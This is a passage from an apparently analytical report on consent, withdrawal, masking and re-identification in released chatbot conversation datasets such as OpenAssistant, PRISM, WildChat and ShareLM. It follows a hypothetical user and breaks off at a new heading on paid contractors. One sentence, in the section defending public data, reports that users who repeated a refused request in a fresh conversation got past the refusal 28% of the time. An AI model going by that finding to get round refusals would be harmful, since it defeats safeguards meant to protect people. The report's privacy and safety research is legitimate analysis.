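If Ruth's message passed review and appeared in the first release, and she noticed it a year later, LAION could easily find it. According to its privacy policy, the project linked each message to the writer's Discord ID or to a code for their email account. The project had also banned people for pasting in ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions, so it knew how to remove everything by one person.

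LAION would first have to wipe the message from its own database, because the ordinary delete function kept the text. Using that function before a release could have been counterproductive, since deleted messages went into the published spam file.

The official downloads would take more work. Each release repeats the same messages in several files and formats, so an accepted opening message from early 2023 could appear in as many as twelve files across the two releases. Hugging Face also keeps earlier versions of files, so LAION would need to purge those too. It would then have to decide what to do with the replies, which belong to other volunteers and may repeat Anna's name or illness. It would probably be best to blank out Ruth's text, check the replies, and keep whatever reveals nothing.

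These steps are worth taking because they would stop new people from getting the message through the official pages, but the licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute the files, and some people did. A copy of the first release is on Hugging Face under an unrelated account and still includes the writers' codes. The hosting platform Oxen.ai also copied the project's data without being asked. On its page, *OpenAssistant*, it labels the account "unclaimed" and invites the project to take control of it. LAION could ask both to update their copies, and the GDPR's duty to pass on erasure requests would probably require this, but LAION has no list of everyone who downloaded the data.

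Some reuse would be easier to correct. The program in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* downloads the first release from the official page, so new users would get a corrected file if LAION kept the same filename. Existing users would keep the old version, because the program skips the download if the file is already on the computer. The program also downloads the file of all trees, including those that moderators had stopped, although OpenAssistant recommends the smaller file for most training.

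The Apache 2.0 licence gives permanent permission under copyright law, which LAION cannot withdraw, but it does not exempt people who hold copies from privacy law. A European company that holds Ruth's message may have its own duty to erase it if she asks, but it is hard for her to find out which companies have it.

LAION also may not have had the rights it licensed. The terms state that neither text entered on the site nor text the AI generates from it is protected by copyright. But a contract cannot decide whether text is protected, and a volunteer's long, original answer might well be. The terms contain no clause giving LAION permission to publish volunteers' writing or license it to others. A volunteer might therefore have a copyright claim as well as a privacy claim, although knowingly writing for a public dataset probably implies some permission. RealPersonaChat avoided this uncertainty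 with a copyright waiver.

Erasure could even draw attention to Ruth, because someone with an old copy could compare it with the corrected file and see which messages were removed. LAION could reduce this risk by handling several requests together and making unrelated corrections at the same time. It should also delete the record that connects her account to her published code. Old copies would still contain her messages, but nobody could use LAION's database to identify her as the writer.

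### Whether later releases removed anything

The second release was an opportunity to leave out messages that people wanted removed, but OpenAssistant's description of it mentions no such removals. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for this release lists only uploads and edits to the description. For the first release, Hugging Face (2023) shows deletions on 14 April 2023, but these were data files that the team replaced the same day.

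The totals also show no sign of a large removal, because every language in the first release has more messages in the second. They would not reveal individual deletions, however. LAION may have received no requests, or it may have left a few messages out of the export without announcing it. Anyone could check which message codes appear in the first release but not in the second, though a message could be missing for other reasons.

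If LAION did leave anyone's messages out of the second release, it did little for those writers, because the first release remained online. The original files from April 2023 were still available in OpenAssistant's *oasst1* more than a year later, and *oasst2* still included its spam file.

Open Assistant now describes the project as finished and the second release as final. LAION cannot leave a new request for the next version, so it would have to reopen files that its volunteers have stopped working on. The privacy policy gives an address for requests at the project's own domain, while both dataset descriptions give one at LAION. The LAION address is probably safer now that the project has ended.

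## PRISM: ethics approval, paid participants and a 14-day withdrawal window

OpenAssistant's volunteers had few formal protections. PRISM, a dataset project led by researchers at the University of Oxford, had most of the standard research ethics protections, including committee approval, a detailed consent form, hourly pay and a deadline for withdrawing data. Its participants also had more need of protection, because the team asked them to discuss their values and controversial subjects, then published the conversations with a profile of each person.

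### Six conversations and a profile

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how people from different backgrounds judge language models. In November and December 2023, they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 adults born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey covering age, gender, work, education, marital status, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. They also wrote a short statement of their values and another on how an ideal AI should behave.

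In the second stage, the team asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, such as work, religion or family, and two about a subject that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant scored the replies on a slider, and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The 1,396 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Subjects included abortion, immigration, workplace disputes and intimate relationships.

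Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For participants in the UK, about 23% of the sample, this rate was below the minimum wage of £10.42 an hour for people aged 23 and over. The legal minimum does not cover self-employed crowdworkers, but it is the least that researchers should pay under the ethics code of NeurIPS, where they published the paper.

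### What participants agreed to

An Oxford ethics subcommittee approved the study, and Kirk and colleagues reprint the consent text in full. The team said it aimed to understand people's preferences and perceptions of AI models' behaviour. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" to any demographic question, and the form listed contacts for the researchers and the ethics committee.

The team clearly told participants that it would publish the data in an open-access repository, with a numeric code in place of each person's identity, and that it might share the data with other researchers. But the form describes only research uses and does not mention training models. The dataset's terms allow people to develop AI with it, and the licence on participants' own writing permits commercial use. Either permission could have surprised someone who took "research" to mean university research.

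The form warned that the models might produce biased, inaccurate or harmful text, which the team could not control, and compared the risk to that of using ChatGPT. The comparison is reasonable for the models' replies, but people who use ChatGPT do not normally have their messages published alongside their religion and marital status. The form listed no risk from publication. It also described the topics only as "various", so some participants may not have realised until after they had completed the survey that the team wanted controversial ones.

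The consent form was more reassuring about identification than the paper. In the form, the team promised participants that their identity "will not be disclosed at any point in data release or publication". The team also warned them that demographic details and survey answers could identify them, but did not say the same about the conversations. In the paper, Kirk and colleagues tell other researchers that a risk of re-identification remains despite their precautions. Participants needed to know this more than the paper's readers did, and they needed to know it before they began writing.

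Participants could stop at any time by closing the browser, but would lose their pay for any unfinished stage. To withdraw their data, they had to email the team within 14 days of submitting it.

### What the privacy check left out

Kirk and colleagues checked every text for personal information with a program called scrubadub. The function they used replaces phone numbers and email addresses with codes, so they flagged any text it changed. They also ran OpenAI's moderation classifier, which checks for 11 categories, including harassment, hate, violence and sexual material.

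| Type of text | Number | Flagged for contact details | Flagged by moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' messages to models | 27,172 | 66 | 454 (1.7%) |
| Models' replies | 68,371 | 944 | 162 (0.2%) |
| Statements of values | 1,500 | 10 | 7 (0.5%) |
| Descriptions of an ideal AI | 1,500 | 16 | 0 |
| Feedback on conversations | 8,011 | 75 | 11 (0.1%) |
| Total | 106,554 | 1,111 | 634 (0.6%) |

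Participants wrote 167 of the texts flagged for contact details. The team read all 167 and found no personal information. It did not read the 944 flagged model replies, because it planned to check a reply only if the participant's message contained personal information.

This shows that the program raised 167 false alarms, but not how much it missed. Kirk and colleagues do not report reading any of the other 38,016 participant-written texts for personal information. If Ruth had included her email address, the program would have flagged her message, and a person would have seen what she wrote about Anna. Without the address, "the only vet in Thornmouth" would have gone straight into the published file.

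The survey asked people to leave out their name, address and email when describing their values. The instructions that Kirk and colleagues quote for the conversations contain no such request, although they suggest family and work as subjects. Participants' messages average only 13 words, so they probably reveal little about the people who wrote them. Many are general questions, such as whether God exists.

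Even a general question can be sensitive once it is linked to a profile. Each participant has one code, which connects the survey to all of that person's conversations, and the file gives the time each conversation ended. The team also published people's own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion, with 264 different wordings for ethnicity alone. Twenty-three countries of birth have only one participant each. Someone who knows that a colleague from one of those countries works on Prolific could find the right profile without reading any messages, and then read the colleague's views on abortion, even if names and phone numbers had been removed from the conversations.

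The text can also identify people even without a profile, as *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) found with supposedly anonymised search queries. PRISM therefore counts as pseudonymised, the term Kirk and colleagues also use.

The team could have reduced the risk by publishing regions of birth instead of countries. Most of its own analysis uses regions, though other researchers would have lost some cultural detail. The team could also have asked someone to read a random sample of conversations alongside the profiles and try to identify the participants.

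### Flagging instead of filtering

Kirk and colleagues published all the conversations, including those that the moderation classifier had flagged, so that researchers could study how models respond to harmful requests and how people with different experiences react when a model refuses. Researchers can also ignore flags they disagree with, which they couldn't do if the flagged conversations had been deleted.

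The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how much the classifier flagged. The results table lists 634 of 106,554 texts, or 0.6%, but the ethics discussion and the data statement in the appendix both give 0.06%, which would be about 64 texts. The 0.06% figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The data statement also puts subcategories such as hate and harassment below 0.003% each, or about three texts, while the detailed results list 514 for harassment alone. The table is more credible because it gives the counts, and they add up.

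Even the correct overall figure understates how often participants' messages were flagged, because nearly two-thirds of the texts are models' replies, which the classifier rarely flagged. The classifier flagged 1.7% of participants' messages to the models. If each flagged message came from a different conversation, nearly 6% of conversations would contain one. Kirk and colleagues also caution that the classifier may miss a lot of harmful content. PRISM may still be less toxic than earlier datasets, as they argue, but the 0.06% figure exaggerates the difference.

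Flagging leaves filtering to the people who use the data. The terms warn them about offensive content and require suitable filtering before training. However, the flags are in a separate file, so a developer who downloads only the conversations gets the harmful text without the flags. Including them in the main file would have been safer.

The flags create a different problem for participants, because anyone can use them to find the most offensive messages, then use the participant codes to look up the writers' age, religion and country. The file records which conversations were meant to be controversial, which gives a fair-minded reader some context. But the consent form promised a "clean" version of the data, which participants could easily have taken to mean that the team would remove offensive messages. The team could have kept most of the data's value for safety research by publishing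 flagged conversations without profiles, or by giving the profiles only to researchers who applied for them.

### Withdrawing at five different times

Suppose Ruth joins PRISM in late November 2023 and uses one of her conversations about values to ask how to support her sick sister, who is the only vet in Thornmouth. If she later changes her mind about sharing this, her options depend on whether she is still within the 14-day withdrawal window.

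If Ruth closes the browser partway through the task, she loses her pay for the conversations but keeps her pay for the survey. Leaving does not withdraw her submitted survey answers. The published dataset includes 104 people with a survey profile and no conversations. Some of them may have left because of technical trouble, since attackers twice disrupted the chat website during the study. Kirk and colleagues do not say whether they kept finished conversations from people who left partway through the second stage. If they did, Ruth could go unpaid for conversations that the team published. The consent statements in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), another study on Prolific, are fairer on this point because they cover both partial pay and data deletion when someone withdraws.

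On day 10, Ruth can email the team and have her data removed. She would have to include something like her Prolific ID so the team could find her records, and her email might reveal her name, which the team had avoided collecting. The 14 days run from submission, so if she completed the survey several days before the conversations, she has less time left to withdraw the survey. The team can delete its own copies, but companies ran 12 of the 21 models and received whatever participants typed to those models. The form does not name these companies or explain whether they would delete anything.

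By day 40, Ruth has missed the consent form's 14-day withdrawal window. However, the dataset's terms let anyone in the dataset request removal at any time, through a form linked from the project's GitHub page. The team promises to act within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. This could help Anna as well as Ruth, though Anna would first have to discover the conversation and then confirm to strangers that it is about her.

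The terms also commit the team to "no further updates" after the first release. Taken literally, the two promises conflict, since removing someone's data is an update. The team presumably means that it will not add or revise material but will still remove the data of people who ask. Ruth may never learn that she can ask, because the terms are written for people who use the data, and the document she saw gives her only 14 days to withdraw. That document also does not state the legal ground for using her data, so she cannot tell whether she could still withdraw consent after the deadline.

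The team had no technical need for such an early deadline. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants and, with their consent, linked their new answers to their old ones. If the team could still match people to their records after 22 months, it could have found Ruth's on day 40. Researchers need a stable dataset for analysis, which justifies some deadline. But PRISM's last participants finished on 22 December 2023, so the window had closed for everyone by 5 January 2024, before anyone could see the published dataset.

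A better deadline would be shortly before publication, while data can still be removed completely. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a dataset of people's decisions in psychological tasks, let participants opt out then and left out those who did. A longer fixed period helps less. The *Co-design* study allowed a month, which would also have expired by day 40.

Some researchers instead delete participants' identifiers early. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), the team told participants it would erase their Prolific IDs from the dataset after paying them. This suits an experiment that records only moves in a game. In PRISM, it would have made Ruth's data harder to withdraw, and Anna would still have been recognisable from the text.

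Once other people have downloaded the dataset, the team, like OpenAssistant's, can correct only its own copies. It would have to remove Ruth's data from the survey, the conversations, the file of flags and a file that repeats each message beside every reply to it. It would have to do this on both GitHub and Hugging Face, where it publishes the data. A later study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), reanalyses the public release and relies on the consent participants gave in 2023. This is normal for public data, but it means a withdrawal request to the Oxford team may never reach the people using the data.

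PRISM-X also created less obvious copies of participants' data. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each returning participant based on their profile, and released the simulated conversations. The simulated participants repeated profile details word for word more than the real ones did, averaging 3.62 compared with 1.36 on a 10-point scale. If Ruth had returned for the second study, phrases from her survey could therefore remain in these conversations even after the team deleted everything she wrote.

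The last case is a request that arrives after someone has trained a model on the data. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1. One learned from all the participants' ratings together. The other also learned a separate representation of each participant, a different mix of ten shared components. For participant *i*, this is *eᵢ = V · wᵢ*, where *V* contains the shared components and *wᵢ* is that participant's own list of ten numbers.

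The team could easily delete Ruth's ten numbers, and the model would treat her as an unknown user. But her ratings also influenced *V* and the rest of the model, so removing their influence completely would mean retraining, which European law does not automatically require. Retraining would take fairly little computing, because the team adjusted a small model with only one pass through a small dataset.

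This model is less likely to reproduce Ruth's own words than one trained on demonstrations. Training made it more likely to respond to a participant's message with the reply the participant preferred, and less likely to respond with the other one. It did not train the model to reproduce the message. But if the preferred reply repeated that Anna was ill, the model would have learned from that text directly.

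Other developers may be harder to persuade. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 26,876 pairs of replies from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 pairs each. Removing Ruth's 19 pairs would barely change the model, so its developers could reasonably call retraining disproportionate. But they would also lose almost nothing by leaving her pairs out of the next version.

The results of PRISM-X also suggest that many developers could do without the participant codes. When people compared four models' first replies, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time and the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time. After longer conversations, how often they ranked each of these two models first did not differ significantly. Researchers studying individual differences still need the codes, but a developer who wants a generally better model could use a version of the data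 without codes or profiles, which would be much safer to publish.

### The ban on re-identification

Under PRISM's terms, users of the data agree not to infer sensitive information about the people in it or try to re-identify them, whether from the dataset alone or by combining it with other sources. Such a ban takes almost no effort to impose and gives universities and companies a clear rule to enforce on their staff. It probably deters most researchers, who have little reason to identify participants and a reputation to lose.

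The contractual promise is much weaker against the people Ruth might worry about, such as an employer, a relative or a hostile stranger, because it binds only those who make it. The licence on participants' writing, CC BY, lets anyone copy and share the text as long as they credit the source, and it does not ban re-identification. Someone who gets a copy from another website may therefore never see or agree to PRISM's terms.

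Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a person who recognises a colleague in the file leaves no trace unless they tell someone. Even if the colleague finds out, it may be unclear whether they can enforce the promise, since it was made to the dataset's creators. The terms also exclude the creators' liability for misuse of the data.

Criminal law may offer more protection, at least in the UK. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. PRISM's ban on re-identification makes the lack of consent obvious. But the offence is of limited help when the person who misuses the data is abroad, and most of PRISM's participants live outside the UK.

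Read literally, PRISM's complete ban on identifying participants would also prevent useful research, because an independent researcher couldn't test whether participants are identifiable, even to report the result privately to the team. The UK offence has a defence for people who test de-identification in the public interest and promptly report what they find. PRISM's terms could include a similar exception for researchers who ask the team first and publish no names.

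The ban would be easier to enforce if people had to give their name and accept the terms before downloading the profiles. The team would then know who had agreed, and could tell them when a participant withdrew. Some users would still pass on copies, and registration would put off some legitimate researchers. The team could keep the conversations open to everyone and restrict only the profiles, although someone would still need to read messages like Ruth's before publication.

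## Chatbot users who agree to publication: BlenderBot 3, WildChat and ShareLM

PRISM's participants knew they were joining a study, but people who open a chatbot usually want help with something like a letter or some code, and may click through a consent form without much thought. BlenderBot 3, WildChat and ShareLM all asked such users for permission to publish their conversations, each on different terms.

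### Three ways of asking

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web, on a public website in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta wanted ordinary users because it could not hire enough crowdworkers, and because crowdworkers' conversations might not reflect what ordinary users care about. Only adults in the United States could take part. They had to accept terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research, and they agreed to leave out personal information. The chat page also had a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research", which they could untick for any conversation.

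From April 2023, WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, without an account, to anyone who would share their conversations (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WILDCHAT*, 2024). Users first saw an agreement explaining what data the researchers would collect, how they would use it, and that they might publish it. The agreement allowed product development as well as research, and let the researchers keep data for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked users to confirm: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared." Only people who accepted both could use the chatbot.

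ShareLM is a Chrome extension that records conversations on chatbot sites run by other companies and researchers, including ChatGPT. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes it as a way for people to donate conversations they would have had anyway. A banner shows when the extension is recording and has a button to pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, where the user can reread and delete them. They then go to the project's server. In the terms, the team warns users that the content of a conversation could identify them, and that once a dataset is released, someone has very likely saved a copy. An ethics board approved the project.

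| | BlenderBot 3 | WildChat | ShareLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users get | A free research chatbot | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Nothing except the chance to help open research |
| Chatting without sharing | Yes, by unticking a box | No | Yes, by pausing or deleting |
| Notice of publication | Terms and a labelled box | Agreement and a separate pop-up | Terms, plus a banner while recording |
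| Personal information | Users agree to leave it out; Meta removes identifying details | Automatic masking | Users are asked to leave it out; automatic masking after upload |
| Technical details collected | Not described | Internet address and browser details | Time, web address of the chatbot and a random user code |
| Changing one's mind | Untick the box for that conversation | Team has removed some users on request | Delete within 24 hours, or ask for removal later |

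WildChat's pop-up is the clearest notice of publication of the three, because it covers nothing else and a user cannot miss it. But it appears before the first message, when Ruth does not yet know that she will describe her sister Anna's illness. ShareLM's delay lets her reconsider after she has written the message and before anyone on the project has seen it. She still has to remember to look within a day, and to think of Anna's privacy as well as her own.

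There is little evidence on how often people use this second chance. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked ten people to try the extension, half said they had used its list of recent conversations to rate or delete some. That figure combines rating with deleting, and people trying out a new tool are more likely to explore its features than people who installed it months ago.

ShareLM is also the only one of the three that describes a way for someone like Anna to report a conversation. Anyone can use its contact form to report one that violates another person's privacy, although Anna would first have to find the conversation.

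### Free access as payment

WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for their conversations, much as PRISM's participants received money for theirs. In 2023, OpenAI charged $20 a month for a subscription that included GPT-4, so the offer was valuable to people who wanted that model. Someone who only wanted GPT-3.5 could get it free from OpenAI and lost little by refusing.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, yet about 30% of the IP addresses in WildChat came from these places. Users there had fewer alternatives and possibly more to lose if someone traced a conversation to them. In one example that Zhao and colleagues print, a user asks whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine.

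European regulators might also question the requirement that users agree to publication before using the service. The WildChat team could reply that publishing conversations was the whole purpose of the service and that they would not have paid for the models otherwise. That is a reasonable answer, and the separate pop-up made the requirement clear.

Users of BlenderBot 3 were freer to refuse, because they could untick the box and keep chatting. But sharing was the default, and people often leave a ticked box alone. European law does not accept a pre-ticked box as consent, though Meta offered the chatbot only in the United States. ShareLM also records by default, but only after someone has chosen to install an extension whose sole purpose is sharing conversations.

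Asking for consent first may change what people write. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHARECHAT* that users behave more respectably when they know researchers are watching. The paper instead uses 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other chatbots had made public, on the assumption that these people decided to share only after a natural conversation had ended.

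The argument has two problems. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, but 6.05% of their messages triggered OpenAI's moderation classifier, compared with 2.9% in ShareChat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that consent makes people behave better. The two groups also differ in other ways, and people probably don't create public links to their most embarrassing conversations. The more serious problem is that creating a link is weak evidence that someone agreed to join a dataset. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some containing passport numbers and medical records.

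### What instructions and masking missed

According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), Meta removed identifying details from BlenderBot 3 conversations before showing them to crowdworkers, training on them or releasing them. This is a better order than OpenAssistant's, where volunteers had to read a private message before anyone could remove it. It is hard to tell whether users kept their promise to leave out personal information, because the crowdworkers who judged more than 7,000 of their messages could mark faults such as "inappropriate" and "off topic" but had no option for personal details.

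Zhao and colleagues masked names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in WildChat. They used Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for finding personal information, along with a name-recognition model and their own rules. They list ten languages that the masking covered, but the dataset contains 68.

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, then examined what was left after masking. They took 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each internet address, so that a few heavy users would not dominate the results. They ran a different detector, a commercial one from Microsoft, over the masked text and dropped the categories in which it made too many mistakes. To find sensitive subjects, they had GPT-4 label each conversation by task and by topic. They checked 20 examples of each label by hand and discarded the labels that were right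 less than 70% of the time. The topic labels they kept were right 87% of the time on average.

The detector found personal information in over 70% of the conversations, even though the WildChat team had already masked such information. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, many of them probably fictional or famous, so the figure does not show how many users revealed their own identity. The detector found a person's name in 89% of the conversations that asked for a story, and it could not distinguish invented people from real ones. Email and home addresses were much rarer, but Mireshghallah and colleagues read those hits and found that nearly all were correct and many belonged to real people. They also found a real passport number.

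The results for practical tasks are more worrying than the overall figure. Names appeared in 48% of translation requests and 46% of requests to write an email or other message, where people often paste in a real message. Ruth's letter to the landlord is in the second group. The paper's examples, with details altered, include a professor's recommendation letter that gives a student's marks and a visa applicant's note to an embassy. The recommendation letter most exposes the student, who never saw WildChat's consent form.

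Mireshghallah and colleagues also report that almost 15% of conversations mentioned a sensitive topic that a detector would not flag as personal information, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The figures for individual topics are more useful, because they do not explain which topics the overall figure includes. It must leave some out, since their table puts education alone at 29.9%.

| Topic | Share of the 5,000 conversations |
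|---|---|
| Money and company business | 7.2% |
| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% |
| Applications for jobs, visas and so on | 4.2% |
| Health | 4.1% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% |

If Ruth had used WildChat, the masking would probably have left the same clues to Anna's identity as other filters do. Perhaps it would have left the name of the town too, since Zhao and colleagues don't mention masking place names.

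The team created another risk by publishing each user's country and state, browser information, and a hashed internet address, which is a code computed from the address. The same address always gives the same code, so anyone can collect the conversations that came from it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude in their ethics section that it is "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". That is too confident, because a user's name that the masking misses in one cover letter may identify them in every other conversation under the same code.

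A person's wording can link their conversations even if their IP address changes. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, a study of how people revise their requests for stories, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found near-identical requests under different codes. They concluded that many came from one person using several networks, and merged the codes into 2,604 "inferred users". Some of these inferred users may be several people who copied the same request from a forum. The team did not try to identify anyone.

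Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest checking for personal details on the user's own device and warning the user before the message is sent. ShareLM could do something similar during its 24-hour delay by highlighting names and illnesses in the list of conversations waiting to be sent. Its masking program currently runs on the server, so the project receives the unmasked text first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues do acknowledge the program's limits and advise against assuming that any shared text is fully anonymous.

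### Explicit content, and who can get WildChat now

Users who don't have to give their names write a lot of sexual and abusive text. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users tested or abused it. Their threshold was low. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages would be enough in a conversation of average length. But crowdworkers also judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's.

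Zhao and colleagues ran two moderation classifiers, OpenAI's and Detoxify, on users' messages in WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of the messages, and both flagged 3.73%. The team read messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so a project that relies on a single classifier will miss many toxic messages. Nearly nine in ten of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the anonymity that protected users' privacy also attracted people who wanted to write such messages. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that some users may have turned to WildChat to avoid a ban from OpenAI.

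The WildChat team labels toxic conversations so that others can leave them out. In September 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues reported that explicit and toxic material was still common, and that the labels miss much of it. They used a language model to look for sexual, fetish and crude bodily content in 2.56 million English requests of at least 20 words.

| | Labelled toxic by WildChat | Explicit | Explicit among those labelled non-toxic |
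|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 33.7% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Requests for stories | 67.9% | 43.5% | 28.5% |

A developer who trains a story-writing model on the "non-toxic" part of WildChat would therefore be training it on a lot of erotica. The 28.5% figure is fairly reliable, but the 3.3% figure is less so, because the team checked the classifying model's labels against human judgements on only 100 requests, and a small rate of false positives could account for much of it.

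WildChat has grown from about one million conversations in 2024 to 4,743,336. Zhao and colleagues first released it under a licence from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit laboratory where several of them worked. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described it as a gated dataset, which people could download only after accepting its terms. The complete current version is on Hugging Face as WildChat-4.8M-Full. Deshmukh and colleagues thank one of WildChat's creators for helping them get access, which suggests that the full version is still not open to everyone. Restricting it is sensible given what it contains, but doesn't affect copies of earlier releases.

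Filtering works better when a developer can tell which messages come from the same person. Shuster and colleagues summarise an experiment in which half the users giving feedback were trolls. A model trained on all the feedback had an error rate of 31%. Judging each message separately reduced this to 19% at best, and also considering the user's other messages reduced it to 12%. Meta could filter this way before release and then remove the user codes, so the result supports keeping such codes internally but not publishing them.

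### Donated histories that nobody can delete

A code that links people to their messages also makes it possible to delete those messages later. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study without such a code. The researchers paid 36 students at a US university up to $20 each to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which totalled 10,536 messages. An ethics board approved the study, and the team removed identifying details before any researcher read the text.

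To protect the students, the team collected no names or demographic details. It stored their email addresses separately, used them only for payment, and then replaced them with one-way codes. It kept no link between students and their histories, so it could not delete a history once a student had donated it. The consent form told students this, and also that they could stop participating at any time.

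The team was honest about this, and the protection is real because nobody who broke into its files could look up a particular student. But the histories cover more than a year of private use, and the students wrote most of them without expecting a researcher to read them. One student asked for an email telling a professor that mental health problems had delayed an assignment. This request appears word for word in the paper, and a student who later regretted sharing their history could not have it removed.

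The team may be able to delete a student's conversations, although the form implied otherwise. The data still groups each student's conversations under a code, so a student who quoted one distinctive message could help the team find the rest. The team would struggle to verify who was asking, but deleting the wrong student's conversations would do far less harm than revealing them.

A better solution is to give each contributor a code that links them to their conversations. ShareLM assigns each user a random code when they install the extension, and asks for it when they want their conversations removed. The project can then find the conversations without knowing the person's name. Ammari and colleagues could have shown each student such a code at upload. Some people would lose it, and a ShareLM user who removes the extension may lose it too, but those who kept it could still have their conversations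 deleted. The deletion code should also be different from any code in the published file.

The missing link matters more because Ammari and colleagues now plan to release the de-identified dataset, after further checks for identifying content. Students agreed that the team might share de-identified data "in aggregated form", which most people would take to mean totals and averages rather than the dataset itself. A student who objects to the release has no straightforward way to be left out.

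### What users consider acceptable

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered the conversations more sensitive than the contents of emails but less sensitive than phone calls or text messages. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their finances.

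To find out what makes sharing acceptable, the team gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether personal information had been removed. People rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each case was and how much it would concern them. The team then estimated how much each detail affected the ratings.

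| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User told, instead of asked for consent in advance | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Personal information left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |

None of the other details had a detectable effect. People were as happy to share with an insurance company as with a university, and as happy to share for personalised advertising as for a public AI research dataset. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedures such as consent and anonymisation than about who gets the data.

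The estimated rating for appropriateness was only 41, below the neutral point of 50, even in the team's baseline scenario, where a US hospital asked for consent, anonymised the conversations and removed personal information. Asking for consent made no measurable difference compared with only telling people, which is surprising given how much weight the law puts on consent. The wording may partly explain this, because "asked for consent" does not specify that the person agreed. After 20 or so near-identical scenarios, people may also have stopped noticing whether the recipient was a hospital or a charity. So although the survey is good evidence that people dislike secrecy, it is weaker evidence that they don't mind who reads their conversations.

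The same people were fairly willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. They averaged 61 out of 100, compared with 37 for their search history and 25 for their email. Responses were similar when the offer was more personalised answers instead of a subscription. This offers some support for WildChat's bargain, but the question was about letting a chatbot use their history, which is much less exposing than letting anyone download it.

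### The case for publishing real conversations

Deshmukh and colleagues defend WildChat by arguing that, without public datasets, only companies would know how people use chatbots. Companies do publish statistics about their users, but outsiders cannot check them.

Researchers have used WildChat to publish findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. Zhao and colleagues tracked toxic replies from OpenAI's models month by month and saw them fall sharply after an update in June 2023. Deshmukh and colleagues found that users who repeated a sensitive request after a refusal got past the refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation, compared with 7% in the same one. *Trust No Bot*, the best evidence that masking fails, was possible only because researchers could examine the masked text.

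Real conversations can also improve models. After Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on its users' conversations and feedback, evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on WildChat, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard chatbot test, slightly ahead of similar models (6.26 and 6.13) but well behind GPT-3.5 (7.94).

These benefits are a strong argument for giving researchers access but a weaker one for letting anybody download the files, because none of the findings about toxicity, refusals or masking required open access. Keeping conversations inside companies is not safe either. In 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed over 340,000 files of users' data. But a company can work to fix a leak, whereas a public release is meant to be permanent.

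Researchers can also avoid making more copies of the conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues plan to release only their labels and each conversation's identifying number, so anyone who wants the text has to get it from WildChat itself. The WildChat team has removed some users' conversations at their request, and people who download the current version will not receive them. ShareLM's researchers instead combined their own data with existing datasets, including PRISM and WildChat, into a collection of over 2.3 million conversations. This is convenient for developers, but a PRISM participant who asks the Oxford team to remove a conversation may not know that ShareLM has it too.

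## Conversations companies pay for: contracts, Community Alignment and the Neon app

WildChat's users gave permission by clicking on a pop-up, but people whom a company hires to write conversations usually accept a contract. The contract is mainly meant to let the company own the text, keep it from competitors and use it again in later models, whereas a consent form should help someone decide whether to take part.

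### What a contractor gives up

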